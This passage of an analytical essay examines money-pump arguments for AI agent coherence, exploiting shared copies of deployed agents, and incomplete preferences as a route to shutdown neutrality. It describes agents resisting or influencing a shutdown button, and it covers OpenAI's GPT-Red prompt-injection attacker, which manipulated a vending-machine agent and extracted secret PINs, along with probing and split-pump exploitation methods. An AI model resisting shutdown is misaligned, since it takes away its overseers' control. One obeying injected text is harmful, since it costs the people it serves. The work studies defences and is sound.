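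Completeness is more disputed. Suppose someone can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still can't choose after the Paris firm adds $100 to the salary. Someone who was indifferent between the jobs would now prefer the Paris one. This person instead has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one option. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences and can't be an expected utility maximiser.

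John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, replying to the post, objects that they consider only agents that judge each trade separately. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can keep its gaps and still avoid the loss. Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI behaves, but doesn't argue this in detail.

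The claim that capable agents won't stay exploitable is also doubtful. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even if every member's preferences are consistent. Companies have kept this procedure under fierce competition, which suggests that the losses are small or that the benefits outweigh them. Bales adds that making a complex set of preferences fully consistent takes a lot of computation, and that developers could put the same effort into something more useful, such as improving the agent's understanding of financial markets.

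Even if the conclusion were true, it would predict little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the fruit trader's victim might have wanted a quince at noon, a pear at one and an apple at two, in which case its three cents bought what it wanted. AI Impacts accepts this but still expects coherence to make a practical difference, because an agent that becomes coherent will probably resemble its earlier self. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire a strange new goal. It would then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

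### How far cheap queries strengthen the argument

A common reply to money-pump arguments is that nobody would bother to look for the pumps. Bales argues more carefully that protection against purely hypothetical exploitation is worth nothing. An agent suffers a real loss only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to do so.

Copies make the preferences cheap to learn, since even the thorough search for cycles costs only about $92. The trader pays this once and can use the result on every agent that shares the cycle. If 10,000 offices run the same agent and each pays nine $1 fees before it stops trading, the trader takes $90,000, which might well be enough to motivate someone to do it.

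The trader still has to hold the right goods, reach the offices and persuade each agent to keep trading. It also has to avoid attention, since one customer's complaint could lead the developer to repair all 10,000 agents at once.

Querying an agent doesn't answer the other objections. However many queries are made, violating continuity still doesn't guarantee a loss, the agent can still remember what it turned down, and "maximises some utility function" is no more informative as a description.

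Offline probing also gives the trader better options than a money pump. Bales notes that fraudsters and better-informed traders can exploit an agent even if its preferences satisfy all four conditions. With the same copies, the trader could search for a false claim that persuades an agent to pay $200 for worthless goods 15% of the time. Trying it once on each of the 10,000 offices would bring in about $300,000, over three times as much as the money pump. Offline probing therefore increases the pressure toward coherence, but by less than it increases the pressure for other changes.

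### What each kind of loss calls for

| Loss | Change to the agent | Measure around the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Being outplayed | Less predictable play, or better play in the worst case | Updates that come faster than a new search |
| Paying up to a known limit | One pricing policy for all copies | Private limits and shopper descriptions |
| Being manipulated | Checking claims before acting on them | Independent records, and approval for large deals |
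| Being money-pumped | Consistent preferences | A shared record of trades |

A coherent agent can still be outplayed. Suppose the rock-heavy player believes its opponents throw at random. Every throw then has the same expected value, so playing rock half the time is consistent with maximising expected utility. The player still loses to an opponent who always throws paper. To stop losing, it needs to choose evenly at random among the three throws or model its opponents better. KataGo's developers likewise trained it on the positions it had misjudged, and this training did not address conflicting preferences.

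In price negotiations, coherence can make the loss larger. For example, a buying agent might always accept the headphones at $120 or less and always refuse them at $160 or more. Between those prices, its chance of accepting falls evenly, so it accepts $140 half the time. The agent has a gap between the headphones and any sum from $120 to $160, although it always prefers to pay less.

Suppose the headphones cost the seller $80 and the agent's first refusal is final. At a price p in the gap, the seller's average profit is

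(p − 80) × (160 − p)/40.

The seller's average profit is highest at a price of $120, where it is $40. At $140 the average is $30, because half the agents refuse. If the developer completes the agent's preferences by setting an exact limit of $140, a seller who has found that limit by probing a copy charges $140, and the buyer pays $20 more than before.

The gap protects the buyer only if refusals are final. A seller who can open a new session after each refusal could keep asking for $150 and would sell after four tries on average. A company that controls all the copies could avoid both problems by having every copy refuse anything above $120, much as an advertiser who buys repeatedly refuses prices it could afford.

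Manipulation also works on coherent agents. To resist it, a buyer needs to check the seller's claims or recognise the trick, as the bargaining agents did when researchers gave them rules drawn from their worst games.

Only the money pump gives an owner a reason to make an agent's preferences consistent, and the owner can stop it without doing so. If all copies could read a shared record of trades, any of them could see that the company had just sold the card it was about to buy. The record could also help prevent manipulation by showing which sellers' goods had disappointed before. Sharing it between companies would work even better, but they may not want competitors to see what they buy.

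Query limits help mainly against long searches. If a provider blocked any account that asked more than 1,000 near-identical questions, the heavier search for a sales pitch would need about a thousand accounts, the lighter one would need 31, and asking about all the pairs of cards would need two. Finding a price limit that copies share takes only seven questions, so no practical cap would prevent it. Providers also can't limit queries to a model whose weights anyone can download.

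TechRepublic recommends mandatory human approval for payments, and software that checks each action against what the user has authorised. If a person paid $40 an hour spent three minutes on each of the office's 100 purchases, the checks would cost $200 a year. They would save $1,500 if they caught half of the false claims. If the office required approval only for large deals, a money pump's $1 fees could escape review, but a cap on the total fees paid to any one trader would catch them.

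### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can search for exploits themselves, before customers lose money, and use the results in training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals use them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is an internal OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections. It drafts an attack, tries it on a copy of the defending model, reads the response and revises. It submits a final version when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. Its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

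OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This successful transfer from offline probing led OpenAI to disclose the weaknesses and begin testing new safeguards.

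Rewards shape what the defenders learn. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and defenders together. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, while the defenders earned theirs by resisting the attack and completing the original task, which discouraged them from refusing to act. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones.

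OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one difficult class of attack, a message imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In scenarios from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red had found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%.

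Part of the improvement carried over to attacks that were not in GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole types of task held back from training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in the best. They say robustness is still far from solved, and GPT-Red has had less training with images and long conversations.

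The training taught the defender whose instructions take priority, with the developer's first, the user's next, and text from web pages or emails last. The reward didn't measure whether the defender's preferences were consistent, so a model with cyclic preferences could earn the full reward as long as it ignored hidden commands and finished its work. The published tests cover attacks, general ability and excessive refusals, so they don't show whether preference cycles became rarer as a side effect.

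GPT-Red also learned to work out a defender's secret PIN by narrowing it down with successive questions, much as the headphone seller found a price limit. In some exercises, defenders earned rewards for never revealing such a PIN. Such training might teach agents to hide a spending limit, which helps against probing but doesn't make them more coherent.

### A money pump split between copies

The published arguments about incomplete preferences mostly concern a single agent that can remember its own choices. They don't seem to cover copies that share preferences but not memories, so the derivation below is original.

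Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus and does not rank B against either. One copy swaps A for B. A second copy, unaware of this, swaps B for A-minus. Neither copy has acted against its preferences, but their owner started with A and now has A-minus.

The headphone buyer with a gap from $120 to $160 is vulnerable to this. Let A be $150 in cash, B be the headphones, and A-minus be $130 in cash. A trader sells the headphones to one copy for $150 and buys them back from another for $130. The owner ends up with no headphones and $20 less.

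The copies won't always agree to the swaps. Assume the agent's chance of selling rises evenly from zero at $120 to certainty at $160, while its chance of buying falls evenly from certainty to zero over the same range. If the trader sells at $150 and buys at $130, each offer has a 25% chance of acceptance, and the trader can repeat a refused offer in a new session. Earning $20 then takes eight offers on average, or $2.50 an offer. These are the best pair of prices, because a wider spread earns more per round but is refused more often. A thousand queries to copies, costing $3.50, would be enough to estimate the chances beforehand.

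A single agent with a memory can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option it has already given up. For example, if it has given up $150, it refuses $130. If its preferences are transitive, this rule never makes it refuse something it prefers to what it has. Suppose the agent holds X, someone offers it Y, which it prefers, and the rule forbids Y. Then it must have given up some Z that it prefers to Y, and so also to X. But in that case it would never have ended up with X.

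The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An otherwise identical agent that had received the headphones as a gift might sell them for $130. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan in this way, because he thinks past events shouldn't change a rational agent's preference between two options. He may be right about rationality, but a developer can still build an agent that follows the rule.

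Separate copies can follow it only if they share a record of their trades. Without a record, suppose that each copy may accept any swap unless it prefers what it already has. Writing A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", the owner is safe from every two-swap loss only if, for all options A, B and C,

if not A ≻ B and not B ≻ C, then not A ≻ C.

A preferential gap breaks this condition. Preferences that satisfy it place all the options in a single ranking, with ties allowed, so they are complete and transitive. Such a ranking also protects the owner against longer chains of swaps, because no copy will swap an option for one ranked lower. The split pump therefore pushes agents without a shared record toward a complete ranking, but not all the way to expected utility maximisation, which also requires independence and continuity.

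The copies could instead trade only when they positively prefer what they would get. They would then buy the headphones only below $120 and sell them only above $160, so the trader could not profit from the gap. But they would also miss good deals, such as buying the headphones from a shop for $125 and selling them to someone else for $155, a profit of $30.

For most companies, a shared record would be the easiest of these remedies, since they already keep accounts of what they buy and sell. The copies would only need to check these accounts before each trade. A shopper who uses the same model through two unconnected services has no such record, and neither service has much reason to build one to save an occasional $20.

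### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Incomplete preferences may also be useful in AI safety. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

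Complete preferences are part of what makes it difficult to keep an agent neutral about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down on Wednesday with 40 reports finished and on Friday with 100. Offering it one more report on Friday makes it prefer Friday and gives it a reason to resist an earlier shutdown. An agent with complete preferences is neutral only when the two plans are exactly tied, while an agent with a preferential gap between them can remain neutral after the extra report is offered.

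Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between plans of the same length. The agent would prefer 100 reports by Friday to 90 by Friday, but have no preference between any Friday plan and any Wednesday plan. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports a test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose shorter and longer games almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time each game allowed.

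The split pump works on these preferences if they apply to a job that copies pass from one to the next. Suppose a supplier of computing time deals with the copies. The first copy agrees to swap a plan that ends on Friday with 100 reports for one that ends on Wednesday with 40, and a second agrees to swap that plan for one that ends on Friday with 10. The company has lost 90 reports, and the supplier has saved most of the computing it would have provided. Unlike the headphone buyer's gap, which limited its loss to $40 a round, this gap sets no limit, because no difference in output makes the agent prefer one shutdown time to another.

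Thornley's full proposal is less exposed to the split pump than this example suggests. An agent seldom knows exactly when someone will shut it down. Under the proposal, an agent that thinks several shutdown times are possible acts as if it can't change their probabilities, and chooses the plan that does best on average. If all copies use the same probabilities, they share a single ranking of these plans, so the pump fails. The pump remains a risk only for swaps that fix the shutdown time for certain.

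Training the copies to have complete preferences would also stop the pump, but it would remove the gaps meant to keep them neutral about shutdown. A shared record would keep the gaps, but if the copies coordinate through it, a worry already raised about single agents would apply to the whole group. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems that agents with gaps need not choose plans they regard as worse than an available alternative. In the discussion of that post, Wentworth worries that such an agent would pick a plan at the start and then defend it, including by stopping people from changing whether the button gets pressed. The post's author replies that an agent that picks one plan today may pick another next time, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal prevent it from interfering with the button.

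A company can avoid this choice by not letting its agents negotiate over their shutdown times. If only the owner can change the schedule, a supplier can't offer the copies a different shutdown time. A purchasing agent loses little, since it doesn't need to trade in its own running time.

Ordinary commercial pressure may be a bigger threat to the proposal than any trader. Thorstad notes that longer running times often let an agent do more good work, and that a neutral agent ignores this. In one of his examples, an agent can extend its game to collect more coins, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. Thorstad also doubts that the case for catastrophic shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify losing that work. A developer that wants the extra work has a reason to give its agents complete preferences about running time even if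 nobody money-pumps them.
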